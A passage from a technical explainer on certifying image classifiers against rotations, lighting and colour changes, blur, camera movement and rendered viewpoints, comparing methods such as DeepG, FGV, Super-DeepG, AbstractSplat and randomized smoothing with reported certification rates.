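| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
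| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

This line isn't yet a valid bound. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, which is higher than any pixel value can be.

The second step bounds how far the pixel value can cross the line between samples. The residual, r(φ), is the gap between the pixel value and the line. It never changes by more than its Lipschitz constant, L, times the change in angle. DeepG finds an upper bound for L by using interval arithmetic to bound the derivative of the formula. For rotation, the rate at which the pixel value changes depends on how fast the source point moves and how sharply the image changes there. A source point 10 pixels from the centre moves about 0.17 pixels per degree, so beside a black-and-white edge the pixel value can change by about 0.17 per degree. L also has to allow for the slope of the fitted line.

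With L known, a finite number of evaluations can cover every angle. Cut the range into N equal parts and evaluate the residual at the midpoint of each. No angle is more than range/(2N) from a midpoint, so between midpoints the residual can fall below the lowest midpoint value by at most

margin = L · range / (2N)

For L = 0.1 per degree, a range of 2° and N = 10, each part is 0.2° wide and the margin is 0.1 × 2 / 20 = 0.01. If the lowest midpoint residual is −0.004, the residual is at least −0.014 across the whole range.

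In the third step, DeepG shifts the line by that amount. In this example, lowering the line by 0.014 would make it valid at every angle. The example uses equal parts, but DeepG repeatedly subdivides whichever part could contain the worst violation until it knows the size of that violation to within a chosen tolerance. For the MNIST pixel, it found a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowered the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

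DeepG finds an upper line in the same way and does this for every pixel. All the lines depend on the same angle, so the verifier keeps much of the relationship between pixels, which intervals lose. The lines also follow each curve more closely. For the pixel in the table, an interval's lower limit can be at most 0.44 at every angle, while the sloping line gives 0.88 at 0.1 radians.

More samples and a smaller tolerance bring the lines closer to the best possible pair, but the improvement soon becomes small. For rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%, Balunović and colleagues certified 96.5% of images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, which took 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, they certified 98.2%, which took 46.1 seconds.

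### Bounds that bend

Even the best pair of straight lines may bound a pixel's value only loosely. The striped pixel's value goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1 between 0° and 11.5°, and no pair of lines encloses it noticeably more tightly than horizontal lines at 0 and 1.

Batten and colleagues therefore use piecewise linear bounds. At each angle, the lower bound is the highest of several lines and the upper bound is the lowest of several. With two lines, the lower bound can follow the V of the striped pixel almost exactly, which halves the area between the bounds. The upper bound has to stay at 1 because it can bend downwards but not upwards. This restriction keeps the region between the bounds convex.

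In the experiments, each bound had two segments. For the lower bound, the method places the bend at the sample furthest below an ordinary upper line, then fits one segment on each side. Each segment must lie on or below all the samples, including those on the other side of the bend. A Lipschitz search then determines how far to shift the result, as in DeepG. Bending helps most when the pixel's curve has a single sharp corner. When the curve has many, the two segments are almost parallel and the bound is little better than a single line.

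Using a small convolutional network and 50 MNIST digits, the complete verifier VENUS certified 20% of the digits for rotations of up to 10° with linear bounds and 48% with piecewise linear bounds. For shear factors of up to 0.2, the share rose from 18% to 50%. VENUS covered the whole range in one run, with a limit of 30 minutes per digit.

Piecewise linear bounds had less of an advantage over linear ones when Batten and colleagues split the range of transformations into parts before computing the bounds. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, they certified 92.9% of the correctly classified digits with piecewise linear bounds and 90.8% with linear ones. DeepG's published figure was 87.8%, but DeepG used a less precise verifier, so more than half of the 5.1-point improvement came from the verifier.

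The shift can be trusted only if the Lipschitz constant, L, is large enough. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the piecewise method and added angles that the original had omitted from its search for the steepest slope. If the steepest slope occurs at an omitted angle, L is too small, and the shifted bound may still be wrong somewhere. Durand and colleagues report no false proof caused by the omission.

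### Fast intervals and certified training

Yang and colleagues returned to pixel intervals and made them fast to compute. Source points and interpolation weights depend on the angle and the size of the image but not on its content, so their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) computes them once for each small range of angles and reuses them for every image. More than 99% of the weights are usually zero, so FGV stores only the nonzero ones. On the MNIST rotation test, FGV took 0.00045 seconds per image, compared with 19.12 seconds for DeepG on the same machine.

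This speed makes it possible to verify during training. At each step, the method picks a random angle θ for an image x with label y and reduces the loss

κ · ℓ(f(T(x, θ)), y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(f̂(T(x, [θ − ν, θ + ν])), y)

Here ℓ is a standard penalty for wrong answers, and T(x, θ) is the rotated image. The first term is the ordinary loss on that image. The second term uses f̂, the worst output the interval bounds allow for angles within ν of θ. This output combines the lowest score for the correct class with the highest score for every other class. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, so the network first learns to classify and then also learns to be easy to verify. Each step handles only a narrow range of angles, but because θ is random, training eventually covers the whole range.

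The resulting networks had certified accuracies of 94.2% on MNIST for rotations of up to 30° and 63.2% on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 10°, both measured on all 10,000 test images. These results depend on the special training. A CIFAR-10 network trained only on randomly rotated images classified 83.7% of unrotated test images correctly, but FGV certified 0.04%.

The team also used certified training on a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. For image rotations of up to 2°, FGV guaranteed that the prediction would stay within a range averaging 5.43° wide. With ordinary training, the guaranteed range was 180°, too wide to be useful. Certified training also reduced the average error on unrotated images from 6.07° to 5.36°, apparently because it limited overfitting.

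### Super-DeepG

In *Certified geometric robustness* (April 2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA present a version of DeepG designed for graphics processors. It keeps DeepG's three steps but replaces the two slowest parts, the linear-programming solver and the repeated subdivision.

In the first step, the best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise raising it would reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the point of contact, calculates the best slope from a formula and keeps the line with the smallest average gap. For the shift, it divides the range into N equal parts and applies the margin formula to all of them at once. The largest Lipschitz constant for the paper's MNIST rotations was 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree, so a 1° range needs N = 247 to reduce the margin to about 0.001.

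The comparison below uses the first 100 test images of each dataset, and the percentages are out of all 100. TinyImageNet contains downsized photographs in 200 classes. "Piece" is the width of each angle range that the verifier handles separately.

| Test | Correct without rotation | Method | Piece | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.38 |
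| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 0.13 |
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.72 |
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | DeepG | 1° | 65% | 2,389.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | 59% | Super-DeepG | 0.02° | 18% | 3.73 |

With pieces of the same width, the two methods certify the same share of images. The rise from 86% to 98% on MNIST comes entirely from using 60 narrow pieces instead of 10 wide ones, and the 98% includes every digit that the network classifies correctly without rotation. The 65% on CIFAR-10 is the same as the 2019 result, which Balunović and colleagues reported as 87.8% because they counted only correctly classified images (65 out of 74).

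Super-DeepG improves on DeepG's speed, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues report a 526-fold speed-up on MNIST, but they ran DeepG on a CPU and their own method on a GPU. They also say that DeepG ran more slowly on their machine than in its original paper. Yang and colleagues measured 78.18 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for DeepG at the same 65%, possibly with different settings. Super-DeepG's 1.90 seconds is about 41 times faster than that, rather than more than 1,000 times faster.

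Super-DeepG also takes its code for Lipschitz constants from Batten and colleagues, so the angles that Durand and colleagues found missing may affect it too.

The results for the other transformations cover small ranges. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 75 of the 79 correctly classified images for scaling of up to 1%, and 69 of 72 for shear of up to 2%. On MNIST, it certified 98 of 99 for shifts of up to one pixel in both directions, in 1.34 seconds per image.

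The TinyImageNet network had no special training for rotation. The 18% of images certified for it are about three in ten of those it classifies correctly. FGV certified 10% on the same network but ran out of memory with narrower pieces. On a CIFAR-10 network without certified training, FGV stopped improving at 23%, even with pieces 0.000002° wide and 443 seconds per image. Narrower pieces should keep helping in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors may explain why FGV stopped improving.

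Yang and colleagues concluded that training a network to be certifiable works better than making the bounds more precise. This no longer looks right on TinyImageNet, where their network of comparable size classifies only 26.0% of images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 13.1% for the same ±5° range. The network that Cohen and colleagues used is more than twice as accurate. It was certified on 18 of 100 images, which is at least a similar share, though the sample is too small to prove that the share is higher. On CIFAR-10, certified training still compares well, with 80.5% ordinary and 63.2% certified accuracy against 74% and 65%.

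### Why splitting the range helps, and why more parameters cost more

The verifier runs separately on each piece of the range, with a separate pair of lines for every pixel. If the second derivative of a smooth curve is at most c, the curve differs by at most cw²/8 from a straight line joining its ends, where w is the width of the piece. Halving the width cuts this gap to a quarter. An interval must cover the curve's whole rise or fall, roughly its slope times w, so halving the width only halves the interval. Straight lines lose this advantage at a sharp corner, but each corner affects only one piece.

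Narrow pieces also make the network itself easier to verify, because fewer neurons then have inputs that could take either sign.

The difference between w² and w affects how many pieces each method needs. FGV certified 63.2% of images on a CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues had trained for it, using 100,000 pieces, each 0.0002° wide. Super-DeepG certified 63.1% on the same network with 1,600 pieces. Both took about one second per image, because interval bounds are much faster to compute.

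Batten and colleagues argue against splitting because each piece requires another run of the verifier, which is slow if the verifier is complete. Their piecewise bounds are meant to cover a wide range in a single run. But for one parameter and a fast verifier, splitting has turned out better. On the MNIST test, Super-DeepG took 0.13 seconds with 10 pieces and 0.40 seconds with 60, and with 60 it certified every correctly classified digit. The piecewise method took 28.3 seconds per digit and certified 92.9% of them.

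When d parameters vary at once, Super-DeepG has to evaluate the residual at Nᵈ points to calculate the shift. For N = 250, this is 250 points for a rotation, 62,500 for a translation in two directions and 15.6 million for three parameters. The margin also grows, because each parameter adds its own L · range / (2N). The number of pieces multiplies with each parameter as well, and Super-DeepG's test with one-pixel translations already used 10 × 10 = 100 pieces.

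Researchers have mostly responded by testing combinations over smaller ranges. Even so, DeepG certified only 34% of correctly classified MNIST digits for a combination of 5% scaling, 5° rotation and slight changes in contrast and brightness. Certified training helped a great deal. Yang and colleagues used it and report a certified accuracy of 92.6% for the same combination.

Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, reduce the problem to a single parameter by running a space-filling curve through the box of parameters and searching along it for the network's worst output. The method handles ResNet152 and vision transformers on ImageNet, far larger than the networks above. But it can report a false result if the search settles on a local minimum and misses a worse output elsewhere. Zhang et al. give conditions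 that rule this out, and they found no false results on a large set of benchmarks even when those conditions did not hold.

Large networks are a separate obstacle for methods that give a full proof. Balunović and colleagues tested rotations of up to 2° on two CIFAR-10 networks with 312,000 and 558,000 neurons. DeepG computed the pixel bounds in about 25 seconds, but the verifier then took an average of 528 seconds per image for the smaller network and 1,652 for the larger one, so faster pixel bounds would hardly have shortened these runs.

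### What the certificate omits

Rotating a square image leaves its corners empty, because their source points lie outside the original. About 7% of the new image is empty at 10°, and about 15% at 30°. The software has to fill these areas, and most of the tests above use black. This is harmless for MNIST, since the digits already have a black background. But a real camera turned by 10° would record more of the road or sky, and possibly a pedestrian who was previously out of view, and the certificate does not cover those images.

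The choice of filling can change the result. Durand and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on simulated sideways turns of the camera by up to 2.5°. They certified 34% of the images when they filled the gap with black and 42% when they filled it with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Neither filling shows the real surroundings. If the stored photograph is larger than the network's input, rotating the whole photograph before cropping it would fill the corners with real content for small angles. Yang and colleagues already handle other kinds of filling by extending the image before the transformation and cropping it afterwards, so their verifier could use real surroundings in the same way.

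Interpolation also differs from taking a new photograph. A stored image has one value per pixel, and any finer detail is lost. Rotating the image blends neighbouring values and usually blurs it slightly. A camera that has turned records the fine detail again, in different positions relative to its pixels and with new sensor noise. The certificate covers the images that bilinear interpolation produces, and a real photograph taken at the same angle will generally lie slightly outside that set.

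Even with perfect interpolation, rotating an image corresponds to only one kind of camera movement. Durand and colleagues show that turning an ideal camera about its viewing axis (roll) is exactly equivalent to rotating the image. Turning the camera sideways or up and down changes the perspective, so no combination of rotation, scaling, shear and translation reproduces it exactly. Moving the camera towards a scene enlarges nearby objects faster than distant ones, so it isn't equivalent to scaling the image either.

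A transformation of the whole image moves everything in it together. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) considers a simulated robot with two linked arms that can turn by different amounts, which no single rotation of the image can describe. The method splits the image into layers, computes DeepG's bounds for each arm with its own angle and position, and combines the layers into bounds for the full image. This requires someone to mark which pixels belong to each object and specify how each one can move.

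## Lighting, colour, blur and camera movement

Dimming the light changes each pixel's value but not its position, so it is much easier to write as a formula than a rotation is. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and a moving camera changes the perspective. An accurate formula for a uniform change in brightness needs no information about the scene. For a camera moving past a flat surface, the formula needs the surface's distance and tilt, and for a camera moving among objects, it needs a three-dimensional model.

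### Brightness and contrast

The simplest formula multiplies every pixel value by a contrast factor a and adds a brightness offset b:

x′ᵢ = a·xᵢ + b

The verifier works on one photograph at a time, so xᵢ is a constant and the formula is linear in the two unknowns, a and b. The set is therefore a parallelogram in the space of images, which linear bounds describe exactly. Its corners are the four images in which a and b each take their minimum or maximum value.

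Suppose a lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between −0.1 and 0.1. A pixel with value 0.5 then ranges from 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3 to 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7. Giving each pixel its own interval ignores the fact that a and b are the same for every pixel. If every pixel of a plain grey wall is 0.5, the pixels stay equal whatever a and b are, but the intervals allow one pixel to be 0.3 while its neighbour is 0.7. They therefore include images of the wall with any pattern drawn on it in greys between 0.3 and 0.7. If the neighbour starts at 0.4 instead, the true difference between the two pixels is 0.1a, which lies between 0.08 and 0.12. The intervals allow any difference from −0.28 to 0.48, including negative values, where the neighbour has become the brighter pixel.

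The formula stops being linear when a value leaves the range from 0 to 1 and the software clips it. With these limits on a and b, only pixels above 0.75 or below 0.125 can clip. Two ReLU neurons per pixel value encode the clipping, as they do for brightness alone. The verifier needs to relax them only for the pixels that can clip, so a photograph with large black or white areas gives looser bounds than one in mid-tones.

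Uniform haze fits the same formula. Blending a picture with a haze colour c at strength s gives (1 − s)·xᵢ + s·c, so a is 1 − s and b is s·c, and no value can clip. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) verified traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 classifiers against haze, contrast changes and blur. They chose these changes because they matter in practice and are usually too large for a pixel ball to cover.

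Changing every pixel by the same rule describes a longer exposure fairly well, but not most changes in outdoor light. A shadow darkens only part of the road and adds an edge that a network could mistake for a lane marking. Glare from a low sun brightens one region and may hide everything in it. Real haze reduces contrast more at greater distances. If it leaves 60% of the contrast of a car 50 m away, it leaves 36% at 100 m and 13% at 200 m. A formula could include this effect if the distance at every pixel were known. Shadows and glare depend on the shapes of objects and the position of the sun, which is one reason to learn lighting changes from photographs instead of using a formula.

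### Hue, saturation and lightness

Semantify-NN, the tool behind the colour results of Mohapatra and colleagues, describes each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid it is) and lightness. The hue scale runs from 0 to 6, with red at 0, yellow at 1, green at 2, cyan at 3 and blue at 4. For a fully vivid colour, the red value stays at 1 over the first sixth of the wheel, falls to 0 over the second, stays there for two more, and then climbs back to 1. Four ReLU neurons reproduce this shape exactly:

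red(h) = 1 − max(0, h − 1) + max(0, h − 2) + max(0, h − 4) − max(0, h − 5)

For an ordinary pixel, the layer computes the new red value as d · red(h + ε) + m, where h is the pixel's original hue, ε is the shift in hue, m is the smallest of the pixel's three original values and d is the difference between the largest and the smallest. Green and blue use the same function, shifted around the colour wheel. Saturation and lightness need only clipping and an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can also express.

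On a small traffic-sign classifier, these layers, combined with splitting, certified hue shifts of up to 2.310 on average, compared with 0.091 when each pixel had a separate range. A grid search found errors at 2.388. For lightness, the certified change rose from 0.005 to 0.332, and the search found errors at 0.365. The tests considered only one randomly chosen wrong class per image, so the change certified against all wrong classes would be the same or smaller.

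Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier using linear relaxation certifies a set of images in a single pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. The average of a red pixel (1, 0, 0) and a cyan one (0, 1, 1) is grey, so one pass over half the colour wheel can succeed only if the network also classifies a greyed picture correctly. Splitting the range into narrow pieces helps because it avoids most of these extra images. Brightness and contrast don't have this problem, since without clipping the average of two adjusted pictures is another adjusted picture.

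It is less clear whether the certified shifts correspond to real changes. A shift of 2.310 is 139° round the colour wheel, enough to turn a red sign green. The shape and symbol may still identify the sign, but the same shift would change the correct answer for a traffic light. A hue shift also leaves white and grey pixels unchanged, because d is 0 for them, whereas a sunset makes a white van look orange. Multiplying the red, green and blue values by three separate factors would describe coloured light better and would still be linear.

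The saturation formula has the opposite fault, because it adds the same amount to every pixel, however grey. If a road surface has a saturation of 0.02, adding 0.3 makes its faint colour differences 16 times as large, and the grey road becomes speckled with bright colour.

### Blur and other filters

A blur filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is called the kernel. For example, a horizontal motion blur nine pixels long has a kernel of nine weights in a row, each 1/9.

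*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) dealt with blur by trying every kernel size. Sizes are whole numbers and a kernel can't be larger than the image, so a 32 × 32 pixel image has only 31 cases, from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32. Running the network on all of them proves the property for that filter without relaxation. But real blur grows gradually, and the proof doesn't cover strengths between those sizes.

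*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) covers a continuous range by blending the sharp picture x with its fully blurred version P∗x:

x(z) = x + z·(P∗x − x), for z between 0 and 1

For a given image and kernel, P∗x is fixed, so the tool, VeriS, computes it once. The set is then a straight line between two images, and a single linear layer with one input, z, produces it. The researchers tested this on three image classifiers from the verification competition, with motion blur in three directions and a limit of 30 seconds per problem. Each row covers 540 problems.

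| Largest blur strength z | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 202 | 294 | 44 |

VeriS "successfully verifies" 78% of 5,508 problems, according to the paper. That figure includes audio and heart recordings and counts refutations as well as proofs. For images alone, the verifiers proved 68% of the problems. When the team instead gave each pixel an interval wide enough for every allowed kernel, the verifiers proved none of the 1,620 problems and found a counterexample for each. Those counterexamples fit the pixel intervals but are not blurred versions of the photograph.

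A verifier's success can depend on how a formula is written. The team also verified time-warping, which speeds up or slows down parts of a recording and uses the same kind of interpolation as image rotation. With the original formula, which contained absolute values, the verifiers solved none of 1,944 problems. After the team merged some layers and rewrote |k| as max(0, k) + max(0, −k), the verifiers proved 947.

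A weak blur in this set differs from a short one. At z = 0.5, a blur nine pixels long leaves a jump of about 0.56 at a sharp edge between black and white, with a faint ramp on either side. This is roughly what a camera records if it holds still for half the exposure and shakes for the other half. A real blur five pixels long turns the edge into an even ramp with steps of 0.2, and the set doesn't contain that image.

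The kernel is also fixed in advance, so proofs for blur at 0°, 45° and 90° don't cover the directions in between. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) addresses this by varying the kernel continuously, and combines the blur with independent noise in each pixel. The noise makes the set more realistic but again adds one parameter per pixel value, which made pixel balls hard to split. A blur whose width varies by a nonlinear formula may need a stand-in network, like the one Refaeli and colleagues put in front of the wildfire detector.

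Blurring a stored photograph also gives the wrong result around bright lights. Suppose a camera can record brightness up to 1, and a headlight with a brightness of 20 fills one pixel. If the camera shakes across ten pixels during the exposure, each pixel receives a brightness of 2, which is recorded as 1, so the photograph shows a pure white streak. In a stored photograph taken without shake, the headlight has already been cut off at 1, so a blur filter spreads it into a streak of 0.1, which is almost black. Such cases are common in night driving. A camera that moves sideways also blurs nearby objects more than distant ones, while the filter blurs everything equally.

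### A moving camera and a flat scene

If a camera photographs a flat surface from two positions, a single formula maps one picture onto the other. This mapping is a homography, and Durand and colleagues use it to verify networks against camera movement. It is a 3 × 3 matrix:

H = K (R − t·nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

K contains the focal length and the centre of the image. R is the camera's rotation, t is its displacement, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and d is the distance to the surface. Multiplying a pixel position, written as (u, v, 1), by H gives three numbers. Dividing the first two by the third gives the position in the other picture, and this division produces the perspective.

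If the camera turns without changing position, t is zero and the surface drops out of the formula, which then holds for any scene. For a sideways turn (yaw) by an angle ψ, their expression for the source point of the pixel at (u, v), measured from the image centre, simplifies to

u₀ = f·tan(ψ + α)
v₀ = v / (cos ψ − tan α · sin ψ)

where f is the focal length in pixels and α is the angle of the pixel to the side of the camera's axis, so that tan α = u/f. With a 60° field of view and a turn of 5°, the picture shrinks vertically by about 5% at one edge and stretches by about 5% at the other. A square sign becomes a trapezium.

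The method then computes piecewise linear bounds as it does for rotation. Because of the division, the source point goes to infinity if the denominator reaches zero, but in the tests that would have taken a turn of at least 72°, far outside the ranges considered. For smaller turns, the source point moves fastest either at an end of the range or at one angle given by a formula, so only a few angles need checking to find the steepest slope.

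Durand and colleagues also made the earlier piecewise method faster. For rotations of 5°, the average time to compute the bounds fell from 87.6 to 7.0 seconds for an MNIST image and from 910 to 99 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. They then used the verifier VENUS on competition networks, with 100 images per dataset. The table shows the share of images certified.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
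|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forwards, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

They attribute the low figures to weaknesses in the networks, which is probably right for some of them. But the bounds enclose more images than the camera could take, so a failed proof doesn't show that any real view causes an error. The verifier also handled each range in one run without splitting it, and splitting had a large effect for rotation. On MNIST, the share certified for yaw fell from 76% for a 1° range to 0% for a 10° range. Verification of the traffic-sign networks timed out 178 times, so their zeros mainly show that the problem is difficult.

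The same doubt applies to a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible. Durand and colleagues certified 16% of its test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. With the focal length of 887 pixels from the earlier runway example, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts a point 300 m away by 0.3 pixels. A network that changed its answer after such a small shift would be remarkably fragile. Searching for counterexamples would help show whether the network is that fragile or the bounds are loose.

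The formula is accurate when the camera turns, apart from the missing content at the edges, but when the camera changes position, its accuracy depends on how flat the scene is. If the camera in the runway example moves 10 cm sideways, a sign 10 m away shifts by about 9 pixels and a building 100 m away by about 1. The homography treats the building as part of the sign's surface, so it can't reveal or hide anything behind the sign.

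The competition results rest on the even less natural assumption that the flat surface is the ground, which is why a sideways camera movement shears the picture in the formulas behind them. This suits road markings and runways, but it means treating a traffic sign facing the driver, or a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, as if it were painted on the road.

### Rendering every view of a reconstructed scene

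To include parallax, the formula needs the shape of the whole scene. Gaussian splatting is a way to reconstruct one from photographs. It represents the scene as a large collection of soft, partly transparent coloured blobs, called Gaussians, each with a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute bounds on every pixel for all camera positions and directions in a given range. Their program, AbstractSplat, follows the four steps of ordinary rendering:

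1. Express each Gaussian's position and shape relative to the camera.
2. Project it onto the image, where it becomes a two-dimensional blob.
3. Work out how opaque the blob is at the pixel. This is greatest at its centre and falls off with distance, at a rate that depends on the inverse of a 2 × 2 matrix describing its shape.
4. Blend the colours from front to back, so that each blob hides part of what is behind it.

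If a red blob with opacity 0.6 is in front of a blue one with opacity 0.5, the pixel receives 0.6 of the red and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the blue.

AbstractSplat replaces each operation with linear lower and upper bounds that hold for the whole range of cameras. Most operations are additions, multiplications and exponentials, which already had such bounds. The matrix inverse and the sorting by distance needed new methods.

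The usual formula for a matrix inverse divides by the determinant, so the bounds become very wide if the determinant can come close to zero. AbstractSplat instead starts from the inverse of a matrix in the middle of the range and adds correction terms that use only multiplication and addition. For ordinary numbers, this is like computing 1/(1 − e) as 1 + e + e² + … and bounding what the omitted terms could add. If e = 0.2 and the sum stops at e⁸, they add less than a millionth. In the paper's example, the usual formula gives bounds 1.22 apart and AbstractSplat's method gives bounds 0.70 apart, while the widest spread found by sampling is 0.66.

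Sorting causes trouble when the camera's movement can change which blob is in front. A blob might then be first, second or third in the list, and bounds that allow for every place can count its colour more than once. AbstractSplat avoids the list by comparing blobs in pairs:

colour = Σᵢ cᵢ·aᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ·hᵢⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and aᵢ its opacity at the pixel, and hᵢⱼ is 1 if blob j is nearer to the camera than blob i and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the same colour as sorting, but each blob appears in the sum only once. In an example with three blobs, the upper bound on a pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574. The formula requires comparing every pair of blobs, so the program divides the image into small tiles and processes the blobs in batches.

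Each step encloses the true result of the step before, so the final bounds are sound for every camera in the range. Narrower bounds are more useful. The table gives the average distance between a pixel's lower and upper colour bounds, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. Camera positions are in each scene's own units.

| Scene | Gaussians | Camera range | Image size | Time | Gap between bounds | Gap from sampling |
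|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.1 in every direction | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | ±10 in one direction | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Garden | 524,407 | ±0.05 in one direction | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | ±0.002 in every direction | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 878,217 | ±0.5 in every direction | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
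| Airport | 878,217 | ±0.06° about one axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Sampling can miss extreme views, so the true gap is at least the sampled one. Even so, the bounds for the larger scenes look several times too wide. A pixel ball with a radius of 8/255 has a gap of 0.11 on this scale, and networks already have low certified accuracy at that radius. A gap of 0.64 corresponds to a radius of about 47/255. A verifier given only these intervals could probably prove very little.

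Splitting the camera range into more parts narrows the bounds but takes longer. For the pine trees, going from 100 parts to 200 reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes. Another way to narrow the bounds is to keep the relationships between pixels. AbstractSplat tracks these through the rendering but drops them when it reports a separate range for each pixel. Li and colleagues name pixel correlations as future work, along with the verification of complete control systems. Their experiments only bound images and don't verify a network.

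An earlier method bounds the images of scenes made of triangles. AbstractSplat was about twice as fast as this method on a pine-tree scene and about 14 times as fast on another. It also handles camera rotation, which the earlier method doesn't. But AbstractSplat's average gap was often larger. For a camera range of ±0.02 on the pine-tree scene, its average gap was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the earlier method.

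Part of the looseness in the bounds comes from the reconstruction. Long, thin blobs have shape matrices that are almost impossible to invert, so a tiny change in the matrix causes a large change in the inverse. In one case, varying a matrix entry by about 1% made an entry of the inverse range from 38 to 52. Li and colleagues retrained the bulldozer scene with a penalty on thin blobs, and the bounds became much tighter. This is a sensible fix, but it also changes the set of images, so anyone who adjusts a scene to make it easier to verify has to check again that it still looks like the real place.

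The soundness theorem guarantees bounds on the images the renderer produces, not on those a camera would take at the actual site. The reconstruction is least reliable in places the original photographs didn't show, which a moving camera may well see. Each blob in this version has the same colour from every direction, so a reflection on wet tarmac stays fixed when it should shift as the camera passes. The scene also keeps the lighting and objects from the time of capture. The method accepts ranges for the blobs' properties, which Li and colleagues used to recolour two trees, move them by 1 m and vary their opacity. But moving a tree this way leaves its old shadow on the ground, and a truck that arrived after the photographs were taken is missing unless someone adds it.

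## Certificates by random sampling for large networks

Verifiers that bound every layer usually can't handle the networks that classify full-sized photographs, but randomised smoothing can. Its original form adds random noise to every pixel in many copies of an image and returns the class the network predicts most often. Instead of adding pixel noise, it can also rotate each copy by a random angle or shift its brightness by a random amount.

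### Voting over random angles

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, draw the transformation parameter from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Let pA be a lower limit on the probability of the winning class and pB an upper limit on that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then keeps its answer for every change of the parameter up to

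r = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. In a normal distribution, 90% of draws lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With s = 10°, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is (10°/2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 12.8°.

The formula comes from a worst case. If the image is tilted by an angle α, the random rotations give total angles centred on α instead of 0. The least favourable network that gives the right class 90% of the votes on the untilted image is correct at all total angles below 12.8° and no others. A tilt of 12.8° puts half the draws on each side of that threshold and ties the vote, while any smaller tilt leaves a majority for the right class.

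Estimating pA from samples makes the radius smaller. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the winning label, pA is at least about 0.867 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius falls to 11.1°. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 24.6° with 1,000 copies and 38.1° with 100,000. Certifying a wide range therefore requires a large s, and the network has to classify strongly rotated copies reliably. At s = 30°, about a third of the copies are rotated by more than 30°.

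### Why real rotations break the formula

The argument assumes that turning an image by α and then by β gives the same image as turning it once by α + β. This isn't true of software rotation, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and blurs the image a little. Turning an image by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30° once, and turning it back doesn't restore the original.

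Ignoring the problem works well in tests. One attack on ImageNet tried 100 random angles within ±30° and kept the most damaging one. It lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 76% to 56%, while the smoothed version stayed at 76%. But the theorem's assumption is false here, so it doesn't guarantee this robustness.

To obtain a certificate, Fischer and colleagues define the interpolation error

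e = T(T(x, α), β) − T(x, α + β)

and look for an upper limit E on its Euclidean length. If the classifier that votes at each angle ignores every pixel change of length up to E, the error can't alter its vote, and the theorem applies again. They build such a classifier by ordinary smoothing with pixel noise, so one vote sits inside another. For ImageNet they used 50 angles with 2,500 noisy copies each, which makes 125,000 runs of the network and took about 100 seconds per image.

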